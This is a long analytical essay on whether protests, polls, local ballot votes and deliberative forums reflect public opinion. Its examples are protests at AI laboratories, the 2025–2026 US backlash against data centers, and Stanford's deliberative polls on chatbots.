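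When such groups manage to protest, legislators seem to take notice. *Revealing Issue Salience via Costly Protest* (Gause 2022) finds that legislators are more likely to support the preferences of minority, low-income and grassroots protesters than those of protesters with more resources. This fits the idea that protest is a costly signal. Marching for a day is a greater sacrifice for someone who loses a day's pay and may struggle to afford the bus fare, so taking part suggests that the issue matters more to them. This responsiveness doesn't help people who never manage to organize a march.

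### When a protest changes opinion

Protest can change what people want as well as reveal it. This effect is hard to prove because protests tend to be largest where opinion is already changing. To address this, researchers compare places where it rained on the day of a protest with places where it didn't, since rain keeps people at home whatever their politics.

The Tea Party, a conservative American movement against taxes and government spending, held rallies across the country on April 15, 2009. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam et al., 2013) found that more people attended where the weather was good, and that those places later showed more public support for the movement's positions and cast more Republican votes in the 2010 congressional elections. Each additional protester produced well over one additional Republican vote, so the protesters' own votes cannot account for the effect.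 This is good evidence that the rallies changed people's views, provided that rain that day didn't affect the election in some other way.

Protests can also turn people away. *Agenda Seeding* (Wasow 2020) found that nonviolent Black-led protests in the 1960s increased the Democratic vote in nearby counties, while violence by protesters probably moved white voters toward the Republicans in 1968. Violence can also split a movement. *The Lifecycle of Protests in the Digital Age* (Boyer, Gauthier and colleagues 2026) argues that large protests need both moderates and radicals, and that radicals who turn to violence drive the moderates out. It illustrates this with the Yellow Vests, who began protesting in France in 2018. In Lohmann's terms, the moderates were the protesters whose presence was most informative.

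A protest may also change what a few people do without changing what most people think. *Right-Wing Protest and Hate Crimes* (Sardoschau and Casanueva-Artís, 2026) used weather data from about 10,000 German municipalities and found that right-wing protests held on pleasant days drew larger crowds and raised the probability of later hate crimes by 8.6 percentage points. Most of the offenders were extremists already known for earlier crimes.

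Protests can change the opinions that polls measure, which complicates any comparison between the two. If a large march persuades people and a poll the next month finds more of them worried, the poll partly reflects the march's effect. An official who treats the two as independent evidence will be too confident about what the public wanted before the march.

### Protests at AI laboratories

Unlike the people at the hearings described above, most of those who march outside AI companies don't live near anything they are trying to stop. PauseAI, founded in 2023, calls for a pause in developing the most advanced AI. On February 28, 2026, it marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta with other groups, including a new British campaign called Pull the Plug.

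Accounts of the march's size vary widely. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 people. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* estimates a peak of 300 and reports Pull the Plug's figure of 500 over the whole day. A participant writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) described marching with "thousands". Inferences from turnout should start with the more careful counts.

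Even by those counts, the protests have grown. PauseAI's London protest in the summer of 2025 drew a few dozen people. In July 2026, hundreds marched between the San Francisco offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as Hunter (2026) reported in *Photos*. In October, protesters in several American cities called for a freeze on AI development, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). About 1,000 people attended a PauseAI rally on November 21, and hundreds marched in London again on December 5, as Mills (2026) reported in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*. Some of this growth may reflect better organization and new allies rather than stronger feeling.

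AI protests draw tiny numbers compared with the tens of millions of Americans who tell pollsters that they are worried about AI. Low turnout doesn't show that the worry is shallow, because each person would benefit from a pause whether or not they marched, and so has little selfish reason to march. Surveys are a much better guide than turnout to how many people are concerned.

The makeup of the crowd is more informative than its size. In London, Transformer's reporter met picture-book illustrators who feared that AI would replace them, people worried about the water that data centers use, and a computing graduate worried about human extinction. PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told the crowd that when people with such different concerns all want AI to slow down, others should listen. Lohmann's model gives this argument some support, since a newcomer's attendance is better evidence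 than that of a campaigner who goes to every march. But a mixed crowd is harder to satisfy. Copyright law, limits on water use and a halt to training new models might each please only some of the London marchers. *Loud and Clear* (2017), a study of the US Congress, argues that protests with a focused message are more likely to influence policy.

A hunger strike is an extreme way to show conviction through personal sacrifice. Elliot Callender, 22, began one outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on November 23, 2026, and *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reported from its tenth day. Callender wants Anthropic to stop using AI to improve AI, to stop developing AI altogether, and to spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty, according to *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026). His fast shows how strongly he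 feels, but it doesn't show how many others agree, and it isn't evidence that Anthropic's research is dangerous.

Protesters with inside knowledge could provide that kind of evidence. AI researchers were among those who demonstrated at Anthropic on November 19, the day its shares began trading (Katsuyama, 2026, *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*). A researcher who has worked on such systems and risks a career by protesting resembles the builder who objects to a warehouse, while one who has called for a pause for years is closer to the regular objector. In either case, officials would learn more by asking the researchers what they have seen than by counting them. Battaglini's limit applies here because nobody has precise information about the long-run dangers of AI, and a larger crowd would not supply it.

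## Did opposition to data centers reflect local opinion?

Data centers in the United States are a good test of how well protest reflects opinion, because Americans protested, answered polls and cast binding votes about them within two years. Where people voted in November 2026, large majorities sided with the protesters. But in early 2025, when local groups were already stopping projects, voters who would accept a data center in their area outnumbered opponents by about two to one.

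### How to count a movement

The most quoted figures, 833 opposition groups and at least 75 projects blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026, come from Data Center Watch, run by the AI research firm 10a Labs. Data Center Watch valued those projects at about $130 billion.

These numbers depend on broad definitions, which Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* set out in 2025. Its researchers search local news, government filings, petitions and social media. They count a group if it tries to stop a data center or the power lines that would serve it, or if it only wants stricter rules or higher taxes for data centers. The groups range from chapters of national organizations such as the Sierra Club to a few neighbors with a petition. A project is "blocked" if officials refuse permission or the developer withdraws in response to local opposition.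 It is "delayed" if opposition, a lawsuit or a long review disrupts the schedule while the developer keeps seeking approval.

A blocked project can reappear at a nearby site. The developer Tract withdrew a $14 billion proposal near Phoenix in May 2024 after residents objected, then announced a similar one nearby three months later with the mayor's support. Data Center Watch treats a new site as a new project, so the withdrawn proposal still made up more than three-quarters of the $18 billion that its 2025 report counted as blocked. The report also warns against blaming delays on opposition alone, since developers also struggle to get financing and electricity. Even counting only cancellations, Heatmap News found 20 in the first quarter of 2026, twice the previous quarterly record, according to Reason's *Expect the Data Center Backlash To Get Worse* (2026).

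None of these counts measures how many people are opposed. Data Center Watch found more than 235,000 petition signatures in the same quarter, or about 280 per group and roughly one per thousand American adults. The counts are good evidence that opposition was widespread and growing, but a town with an opposition group could still have a majority in favor.

### What the polls found, in order

Opinion moved so fast in this period that polls could be out of date by the time they were published. A November 2025 survey by Harvard and MIT found 40% for and 32% against a local data center, as reported in Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows*. Harvard's own account came out in April 2026. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, published in May, used interviews from March.

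The longest series comes from the polling firm Change Research. Its *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* reports that the share of registered voters who supported building data centers across the country fell from 65% in March 2025 to 45% in December and 36% in April 2026. The table lists the firm's local question with those of other pollsters, including the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favors building more data centers. ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) describes its poll with the research firm Public First. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* compares the second Annenberg survey with the spring one.

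| Interviews | Poll | Support a local data center | Oppose | Opponents among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Change Research | 51% | 26% | 34% |
| November 2025 | Harvard and MIT, in Axios | 40% | 32% | 44% |
| December 2025 | Change Research | 36% | 52% | 59% |
| February–March 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 21% | 49% | 70% |
| March 2026 | Gallup | 27% | 71% | 72% |
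| April 2026 | Change Research | 25–26% | 65% | 72% |
| June–July 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 14% | 61% | 81% |
| August 2026 | ITIF | 26% | 46% | 64% |

The last column leaves out people who were neutral or had no opinion. Annenberg and Gallup interviewed people at nearly the same time, and their figures for opposition differ by 22 points. But Annenberg's respondents could say they neither supported nor opposed a data center. Among people who took a side, the two polls differ by only two points.

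Two gaps are harder to explain. The Harvard and MIT survey was much more favorable to data centers than the Change Research poll a month later. The Harvard and MIT survey also asked what a data center would do for jobs and growth, and if those questions came first, they would have brought benefits to mind. The ITIF poll could mean that opposition softened in August, but it asked about data centers as one of ten kinds of development, and later evidence makes that softening unlikely.

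Some of this opposition was loosely held. *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans* (Clark, Halsey and Alvarez, 2026) reports a March 2026 survey in which 52% supported a ban at the national, state or county level, while 45% were unsure about a national one. About 10% supported both a ban and a data center in their own county. The researchers think these people did not realize that a ban would block the data center.

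### Leading opinion or changing it

Protests against data centers came before the shift in national opinion. In November 2024, voters in Warrenton, Virginia, removed every town council member who had supported a data center that Amazon wanted to build there, according to Data Center Watch. Four months later, Change Research found that voters nationwide favored local data centers, 51% to 26%. The Warrenton result would have been a badly wrong estimate of national opinion at the time, though it was a good indication of where opinion was heading.

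The protesters may have learned about the problems with data centers before other people did. Virginia had far more data centers than most states, so its residents knew about the noise and the power lines before people elsewhere had thought about them. In Lohmann's model of protest, turnout is informative when protesters have this kind of knowledge. But the protesters may also have changed other people's minds, and the building boom could have driven both protest and opinion. Heatmap News' *Data Centers Are the New NIMBY Battleground* found that opposition tends to appear where companies propose and build the most projects.

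The timing suggests that a more hostile public helped groups opposing data centers multiply, because most of the shift in opinion came before the movement's fastest growth. In the Change Research polls, local opposition rose by 26 points between March and December 2025, then by another 13 by April 2026. The number of groups that Data Center Watch counted rose from 142 to 396 by the end of 2025, then to 833 three months later. The early groups could still have started the shift in opinion.

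Protest could plausibly spread opposition through publicity. Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers’ impact in key areas* reports that in January 2026, 67% of people who had heard a lot about data centers thought they were bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little. But people who are already worried also read more about data centers. A better test would compare places where it rained on the day of a rally with places where it didn't, as the Tea Party research did.

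Local bans may also spread between counties. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) examined counties that shared an opposition group with a neighboring county that had just restricted data centers. After adjusting for other differences, these counties were 5.8 percentage points more likely to adopt their first restriction in a given month. But there were only five such cases, and the 95% interval runs from a decrease of 1.2 points to an increase of 12.7.

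The later rise in opposition probably did not come from growing dislike of AI in general, since views of AI held steady between the two Annenberg surveys.

### The votes of November 3, 2026

In *Voters favored limiting data center development*, an article for the election reference site Ballotpedia, Bonatesta (2026) counted 41 local ballot measures on data centers. Voters took the restrictive side in 40 of them. They approved 27 measures that limited data centers or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans and twelve partial ones. In the other 13 of those 40, voters must have rejected proposals that would have helped data centers. Many news outlets used this count.

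Miklian counted 42 ballot questions in 39 places, and the side favoring restrictions won all of them. Its share of the vote ranged from 60.1% to 88.3%, with a median of 77.2%. Voters approved all 26 binding bans, pauses and conditions on developers, and rejected all six binding proposals to permit or assist development. The remaining ten questions were advisory, so officials could ignore the results.

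The counts disagree about the exception because they include different measures. In Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people, residents voted 325 to 105 against requiring an independent review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved any large development (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). Miklian's list would exclude this measure because the list covers only questions specifically about data centers.

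Harwood's vote is weak evidence that the town welcomes data centers. The measure would not have affected the data center Applied Digital was already building there, and the mayor, who opposed the measure, rejected the idea that the vote was simply a referendum on data centers. Voters could have objected to the paperwork it would have required for a factory, whatever they thought of data centers. Residents who had campaigned for the measure blamed its defeat largely on the campaign against it, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026).

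Without Harwood, the counts still differ, with 40 measures on one list and 42 on the other. The lists also cover different places. Stanciuc's 41 measures were in ten states (*Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026), while Miklian's 42 questions were in eight. These discrepancies matter little for the conclusion, because data centers lost everywhere that voters faced a question specifically about them.

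### Which towns get to vote

Most American towns have never held a vote on data centers, and Ohio alone held 21 of the 41 votes. Residents often have to force a vote themselves, as in Clarksville, Arkansas, where they submitted 425 signatures to challenge each of two financing plans for a data center, according to *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026). People who are content with a data center have no reason to collect signatures, so the record of 40 out of 41 overstates how often a randomly chosen town would vote against one.

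The bias may be modest, though. In an NBC News exit poll that Stanciuc cites, 76% of voters nationwide said they would oppose a new data center in their community, almost the same as the median of 77.2% in the towns that voted. The match is partly luck, because the poll asked about a hypothetical data center while the ballot measures ranged from advisory questions to permanent bans. Still, we would expect a wide gap if only unusually hostile towns had voted.

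Party politics can't explain the results either. Of the 38 places Miklian could match to 2024 election results, 29 had voted for Trump, and in polls, Republicans are less opposed to data centers than Democrats. The restrictive side got 79.7% of the vote in Trenton, Ohio, where Trump won 77.0% of the two-party vote, and 82.4% in Granville, Ohio, where Kamala Harris won 64.7%.

Some of the most hostile places may also never have needed a vote. By October 2026, local governments in 445 counties had adopted 603 restrictions, and Miklian found no record of a proposed data center in 256 of those counties. But the number of restrictions is a poor guide to opinion. Clark and colleagues found similar support for a statewide ban in Texas and Michigan, but only one Texas county had a ban, compared with twelve in Michigan. Much of that difference is probably due to what each state's law lets counties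 do.

### Were the hearings representative?

Views expressed at meetings about data centers seem to have matched local votes much more closely than those at the Massachusetts housing meetings, where speakers gave a distorted picture of their towns. In *Local community opposition to data centers is clear and growing*, Rauh, Reece and Simko (2026) transcribed 1,707 local government meetings where people discussed data centers, and had an AI model classify each passage by speaker and tone. In meetings where members of the public did most of the talking, negative passages outnumbered positive ones by about 60 percentage points. Where only officials spoke, positive passages outnumbered negative ones by nearly 25 points.

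A 60-point lead means roughly 80% negative and 20% positive, or four to one. In the median ballot question, the restrictive side won by about 3.4 to one. By the equation in the previous section, opponents were therefore about 1.2 times as likely to speak as supporters, compared with 5.5 times for housing in Massachusetts. This estimate is rough because the meetings and votes took place in different towns and at different times.

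Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026) asked 1,000 adults in May 2026 how they would respond to a local proposal, and their answers support the same conclusion.

| Action | Would do it to oppose | Would do it to support |
|---|---|---|
| Contact a local official | 27.9% | 9.5% |
| Speak at a local meeting | 25.5% | 8.9% |
| Sign a petition | 40.1% | – |
| Attend a protest | 20.4% | – |

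Among potential speakers, opponents outnumber supporters by 2.9 to one. The ratio was about 2.6 to one in the spring polls by Gallup and Change Research, so opponents are barely more willing to speak than supporters. The imbalance among speakers would mainly reflect the imbalance in opinion.

These are only intentions, and many people will not follow through. In a town with 8,000 adults, the survey would predict more than 2,000 people speaking against a data center. If supporters are less likely than opponents to follow through, the actual imbalance between them would be larger than these figures suggest. That seems likely, because Gallup found that 48% of respondents strongly opposed a local data center and only 7% strongly favored one.

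### Not here, or not anywhere

Developers often attribute this opposition to self-interest, the "not in my backyard" attitude. In its polls, Change Research asked respondents about building data centers both across the country and near their homes, which allows a rough test of that explanation.

In March 2025, 14% opposed building data centers nationally and 40% opposed building them near home. If everyone in the first group was also in the second, about two-thirds of those who opposed a data center near home objected only to having it nearby. By April 2026, national opposition had reached 53% and opposition near home about 74%. On the same assumption, less than a third of those who opposed one near home then objected only to having it nearby, and the rest opposed building them anywhere in the country.

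Living near a data center today makes little difference to people's views, according to Pew research cited in *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* (Bove, 2026). About 38% of Americans live within five miles of one. Miquel Vila, the lead analyst at Data Center Watch, told Bove that people far from any data center now oppose them because "what they oppose is AI". That may be true of some, but they may also worry about electricity prices, which can rise well beyond the town that hosts a data center.

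### Bills, quality of life or AI

In the Harvard and MIT survey, 66% expected a data center to raise electricity prices, while nearly two-thirds expected long-term jobs. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reports that people who expected lower electricity prices were 36 points more likely to support a data center than those who expected higher ones. This difference shrank by about half once a statistical model accounted for people's other expectations. In predicting support, expected quality of life in the community was nearly three times as important as any other factor, although Axios described it as twice as important as electricity prices.

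The result is weaker than it sounds, because quality of life overlaps with the other factors. Suppose a resident expects a data center to add $30 a month to his electricity bill, and so tells the pollster that it would make life in his town worse. The model will attribute much of his opposition to quality of life, even though the bill is the cause. Asking whether a data center would make a community worse is also close to asking whether someone opposes it. The survey is good evidence that people weigh several things at once, but it does not show that developers could ignore electricity prices.

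Support for a local data center also falls when pollsters mention higher energy bills. In a POLITICO poll from February 2026, it halved when the question added $10 to monthly bills, according to E&E News. With a $25 increase, 48% of people who had been open to a local project said they would oppose it.

People mention AI more often when the pollster lists it as an option. When Gallup asked opponents to give reasons in their own words, half mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy. About a fifth mentioned quality of life, a similar share mentioned economic costs, and AI came up mainly in the remaining answers. Verasight let people choose from a list, and 43.7% chose job losses from AI or automation, while 36.5% chose AI changing society for the worse. Some of them may already have had these concerns without thinking to mention them, and others may have chosen them only because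 they were listed.

ITIF and Public First varied what the data centers would be for. They asked whether America should build more of each kind, and found the following:

| Purpose | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Online banking, video streaming and photo storage | 42% | 24% |
| Storing government data | 37% | 26% |
| Training AI models | 31% | 33% |

ITIF describes the result for banking and video as majority support, but 42% is a plurality. The comparison also adds services that most people already use and like, so it doesn't isolate the effect of mentioning AI. Change Research tested that effect more directly. Half of its questions said that data centers power technologies such as AI, and the other half said only that they store information and process data. National opposition was 55% when the question mentioned AI and 51% when it didn't, and the local results hardly differed. By April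 2026, many people probably thought of AI even when the question didn't mention it.

Researchers at the University of Virginia reached a conclusion closer to ITIF's, using a randomized experiment that compared reactions to data centers, warehouses, nuclear power plants and landfills. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) reports that people judged the other facilities on their own pros and cons but treated data centers as a question about the AI industry. The Harvard and MIT researchers had concluded that people judge data centers like any other big industrial project. Both teams could have been right when they did their surveys. In November 2025, data centers were more popular than petrochemical plants and somewhat less popular than car factories and warehouses. By August 2026, ITIF found them far less popular than the other nine kinds of development, and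 49% of respondents would rather leave land empty than put a data center on it, even if the land had no other use.

The Annenberg survey provides the best evidence that opposition to data centers isn't mostly about AI in general. Heavy AI users were almost as likely to oppose a local data center as people who hadn't used AI in the past month (60% compared with 64%), even though far fewer of them expected AI to affect the country badly (29% compared with 54%). If general views of AI were driving the opposition, heavy users should be much less opposed than non-users. But the two groups may share narrower objections to the AI industry, such as the complaint, made by 59% of voters in Bove's report, that companies will keep most of the gains.

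### What it would take to change their minds

Some opposition depends on the terms on which data centers are built. In December 2025, Navigator Research found a net rating of +44 for a message about building them in a way that protects consumers and makes technology companies pay their share, compared with +4 for a message about slowing or stopping construction. Opinion has become more hostile since then, so the gap might be smaller now.

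Rules on AI may also reduce opposition. The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* reports that 57% opposed a local data center with no AI-specific rules, while 38% opposed one with safety guardrails. Guardrails on AI models don't reduce a data center's noise, so the difference suggests that concern about AI was part of some people's opposition. But the institute campaigns for such rules, and mentioning that a project has none makes it sound reckless. A fairer comparison would have described the first data center without mentioning rules.

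In Germany, support for data centers depended heavily on the operator's nationality. Heering and Voeten (2025), in *How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support*, used a conjoint experiment that varied the energy source, the effect on electricity prices and the operator. Cleaner power and lower prices affected support, but the preference for German or European operators over American or Chinese ones was particularly strong, even compared with the effect of large price increases. An American developer that switched a project to clean power could still face opposition because of its nationality.

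Large payments might persuade many people to support a local data center. For the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), the University of Virginia team asked 2,642 Americans who didn't support one what one-time tax rebate for every resident would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, and 22% wanted more than $1 million. Giving every resident $10,000 would cost a county of median size about $240 million.

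Supporters made up about 17% of the full sample, so a company would need to win over roughly 40% of everyone else to reach a majority. If the answers are accurate, it could do this for somewhat less than $10,000 each. However, the offer was hypothetical, and the question described a negotiation, which gives people a reason to ask for more than they would accept.

The amounts suggest that most holdouts want more than help with their bills. Someone whose electricity costs rose by $25 a month would take 33 years to lose $10,000. The median was $50,000 for households with incomes above $150,000 and $10,000 for those below $75,000. But $10,000 makes less difference to rich people, so the gap doesn't show that they object five times as strongly. An official who used these amounts to measure how strongly people object would give the wealthy extra weight.

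### Voting against a building

The November votes are strong evidence that residents of those towns didn't want the data centers or terms on offer. They are much weaker evidence of what residents thought about AI, because none of the towns could decide whether the country would have it. A resident who uses a chatbot every day could vote to ban local data centers and keep using it, since it can run on computers in another state.

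If enough towns reject data centers, AI companies will have less computing power, and users may face higher prices or slower services. The 53% of voters who opposed building data centers anywhere in the country come closer to rejecting growth in AI computing than people who oppose only local ones. But the survey question didn't mention these consequences, and voters can oppose new data centers while wanting to keep the AI that existing ones provide.

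## What changes when a sample of the public studies AI and discusses it?

Few people who vote on a data center or answer a poll about AI have heard both sides argue about the consequences. In a deliberative poll, researchers let a sample of the public hear those arguments before asking what they think. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run several on AI since 2023, most of them with Meta. Afterward, participants more firmly wanted control over their own data. On most other questions, the discussion changed their opinions less than the before-and-after figures suggest.

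### A weekend on chatbots

The political scientist James Fishkin, who directs the lab, developed deliberative polling in the 1980s. Meta's forum of October 28 and 29, 2023, is a well-documented use of it on AI. ChatGPT was not yet a year old, so participants were judging much weaker chatbots than today's. The procedure that Chang and colleagues describe had seven steps:

1. The polling firm YouGov interviewed about 16,300 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and a third of them were interested in taking part.
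2. The organizers invited 3,974 of these volunteers to deliberate and kept another 1,502 as controls, who would only answer surveys.
3. Both groups rated proposals about chatbots, mostly on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support).
4. Participants received briefing materials with arguments for and against the proposals. An advisory committee had vetted them.
5. Participants discussed 38 proposals in small groups by video. Software managed the speaking order, prompted quiet people to talk and moved each group through the agenda.
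6. Each group agreed on questions for experts with competing views, who answered them in sessions for everyone.
7. Both groups rated the proposals again. In all, 1,545 participants and 1,108 controls finished.

In a deliberative poll, each person fills in the final survey alone. No group had to reach a decision, so participants lacked the reason to compromise that a supermajority rule like the Snohomish assembly's gives people.

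### What the control group rules out

People may change their answers between two surveys for reasons unrelated to the forum. They read the news, and answering a question once may make them think about it. The controls had the same news and the same surveys, so subtracting their change gives an estimate of what the weekend did:

effect of the forum = participants' change − controls' change

One proposal would let chatbots use a person's past conversations to improve the service without telling them. American participants' average rating of it fell from 5.11 to 4.15. The control group, which received no briefing, also lowered its rating, from 5.14 to 4.77. The forum therefore lowered the rating by about 0.6 points, and a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate that effect by about 60%.

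The table applies the same subtraction to some of the proposals on humanlike and romantic chatbots.

| Proposal | Country | Participants' change | Controls' change | Difference | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As humanlike as possible, even if the user isn't informed | United States | −0.54 | −0.12 | −0.42 | No |
| Same | Germany | −0.69 | −0.50 | −0.19 | No |
| Same | Brazil | −0.61 | −0.09 | −0.52 | Yes |
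| As humanlike as possible, if the user is informed | Spain | +0.90 | +0.20 | +0.70 | Yes |
| Any use, including romance, if the user is informed | Germany | +0.53 | −0.07 | +0.60 | Yes |
| Any legal use, whether or not the user is informed | United States | −0.34 | −0.09 | −0.25 | No |

Participants in all four countries turned against humanlike chatbots that don't inform the user, but the shift was significantly larger than the control group's only in Brazil. The difference in the United States could still be real, since a few hundred people are too few to detect a small effect reliably.

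In Spain, the share of forum participants who wanted humanlike chatbots rose from 38% to 54%. Chang and colleagues give no control figures for that question. But support for humanlike chatbots that do inform the user rose much more among Spanish participants than among controls, so the forum probably explains some of the increase.

Views on romantic chatbots were mostly stable. After deliberating, more than 70% of participants in every country wanted chatbots to stick to friendly companionship, about as many as before. The exception was Germany, where support for letting informed users have romantic relationships with chatbots rose from 26% to 37%, while opposition stayed at about 50%.

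The German result passes the control test, but it may still be partly a statistical artifact. German participants started 1.1 points more opposed than the controls, and when two groups differ partly by chance, they tend to differ less when measured again. Of the eight statistically significant German differences, five were cases where the groups had started significantly apart, and the gap narrowed in all five.

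Some of the differences could also be due to chance, because there were so many comparisons. Chang and colleagues tested 36 proposals in each of four countries, making 144 comparisons, and found 30 significant differences. Chance alone would produce about seven. Spain had eleven and the United States only four, while chance would produce about two in each country.

The most credible changes are in views on reusing past conversations, because similar changes appeared in several countries. In Brazil, Spain and the United States, participants turned against secret reuse significantly more than the controls did. They also became significantly more supportive of reuse when the user is informed and can see and delete the history. Germans moved the same way on both, but not by enough to rule out chance.

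The best-known result is much less secure. The share of Americans who saw AI's impact as positive rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, but the comparison with controls does not include this result. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026), the measure combines three questions about AI's effect on people's everyday life, work and personal life. It is therefore closer to the October 2026 poll question about whether AI was good for respondents personally than to the one about society.

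Even if the forum caused the increase, its arguments may not be the reason. The share of American participants who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose from 59.5% to 71.3%, so some of them tried a chatbot for the first time around the event. If they found it useful, that alone could have raised their opinion of AI.

After the forum, participants had better-informed opinions than most survey answers reflect, but they were still far from expert. One of the technology's main faults is that chatbots hallucinate, or present false information as fact. When asked what hallucinating means, 34% of the Americans answered correctly before the forum and 50% afterward.

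### Later forums, and the cost of consent

Stanford's later forums discussed new products and a law. The figures for October 2024 come from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025).

| Date | Participants | Controls | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Nearly 900 in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey | 1,033 | AI agents |
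| October 2025 | 202 across the United States and 52 in Colorado | 273 and 67 | Colorado's law on automated decisions |
| November 2025 | 319 in the United States | – | AI glasses |
| November 2025 | 503 in the United States and India | – | AI agents |

Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that in 2024 people preferred agents that let users actively choose what the agent remembers. They also favored humanlike agents that respond to emotional cues, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*.

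The 2025 forum on agents had similar results. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favored agents for low-risk tasks. They were wary of agents in medicine and finance, but were open to these uses with safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completes it. The lab planned another forum with more companies for later in 2026.

Participants in all these forums said they wanted to be informed and in control. That is useful for designers to know, but many of the proposals made consent sound effortless, and people were less enthusiastic when getting it involved a visible nuisance. In the 2023 forum, the share of Americans who wanted a chatbot to identify itself in every reply fell from 34% to 19%, and most of those who dropped that option seem to have switched to less frequent reminders.

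The forum on AI glasses had a similar result. Afterward, 86% of participants supported glasses that record only when the wearer tells them to, compared with 46% for glasses that select what to record but interrupt the wearer for permission. A company that added pop-ups in response to demands for consent would probably disappoint many of the people making those demands.

Some of the large changes in the glasses forum came from people making up their minds. Opposition to glasses that watch constantly and automatically select what to record rose by 18 points, from 54.7% to 72.7%. The share with no opinion fell by 9.4 points, the middle group by 6.4 and supporters by 2.2. Unless many people switched sides in both directions, few supporters became opponents. Stanford also surveyed a control group twice but compared it with participants only at the start, so it's unclear how much of the 18-point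 rise the discussion caused.

The Colorado poll was the only one of these about a law. Its topics, as listed by the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, include AI in workplaces, health care and housing, and the legal duties of companies that build or use such systems. That focus makes it more relevant to a legislature than a forum on how chatbots should behave. But only 52 Coloradans took part, so a difference of less than about 15 percentage points between their views and the national sample's could be due to chance.

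### Arguments without discussion

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation offers a cheaper way to get informed answers. In its policy simulations, people read a briefing, judge arguments for and against a proposal, and then say whether they favor it. They do this without questioning experts or talking to other participants.

*Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Program for Public Consultation, 2025) surveyed 1,202 American adults in the summer of 2025. One proposal would require AI programs to pass a government test for bias, security flaws and legal violations before anyone could use them to make important decisions about people, for example in hiring, banking or health care. Support was 79% overall and above 80% among both Republicans and Democrats. A similar survey in 2024 found 81% support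 overall.

Most respondents found each argument against regulation convincing (59% to 69%), including the argument that too much caution would hurt innovation, but even more found each argument for regulation convincing (77% to 84%). Even using the lowest figures, at least 36% must have been convinced by arguments on both sides. These are the ambivalent people that Zaller and Feldman described, and most of them must still have ended up favoring testing.

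Supporters had therefore considered a drawback that most polls on regulation leave out, though nobody told them how large it would be. The survey has other weaknesses. Its respondents came from opt-in panels, and only 7.9% of those invited took part. All the reported answers come from people who had seen the arguments, so the results don't show whether the arguments changed anyone's mind.

### Who gives up a weekend

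In the United States, fewer than one in ten of the people YouGov interviewed for the 2023 forum finished it. Those who did were unusually likely to have used a chatbot. Before the event, 59.5% had used ChatGPT or a similar product, while Pew Research Center found that 18% of American adults had used ChatGPT by July 2023 and 23% by February 2024. The questions differ slightly, but not enough to explain the gap.

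The share of chatbot users in the forum probably affected the results, and YouGov's weights did not adjust for it. American users were about 20 points more favorable to humanlike chatbots than non-users. If the share of users was about 36 points too high, that would have raised support by roughly 7 points. After deliberating, 43% of the Americans favored humanlike chatbots and 39% did not, so a sample with a representative share of users might well have leaned against them.

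Fishkin addresses worries about selection by comparing participants with people who didn't deliberate, in their opinions as well as their demographics. The American sample did well on this test, since participants and controls differed significantly at the start on only one of 36 proposals. But the controls had also said they were interested in attending, so the comparison shows that the organizers divided the volunteers fairly, not that volunteers resemble the two-thirds of people who weren't interested.

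A better design was available from a 2021 deliberative poll on climate policy, in which researchers drew the control group as a separate representative sample from a randomly recruited panel. Comparing participants with such a group would show whether people who agree to deliberate start out with different views.

Fishkin also argues that the alternatives are worse, because hearings and petitions attract people with strong motives to take part. This is a fair reply when the choice is between a deliberative poll and a public hearing. It is less persuasive when a good random-sample survey is available, since the survey may represent the public better even though its respondents know less.

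### Who writes the briefing

A briefing can sway people through what it includes. To guard against this, Fishkin has a committee check whether the materials are accurate and balanced. Participants then question experts who disagree with each other, and can raise points that the briefing missed.

Some evidence suggests that the 2023 materials didn't simply promote AI. Among Americans, agreement that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data rose by 12 points, while agreement that they save companies time and resources rose by only 4. In the glasses forum, 20% thought the discussion platform sometimes tried to influence their group's opinions, so most people didn't notice any steering. But people may not notice a slanted briefing, especially on a subject new to them.

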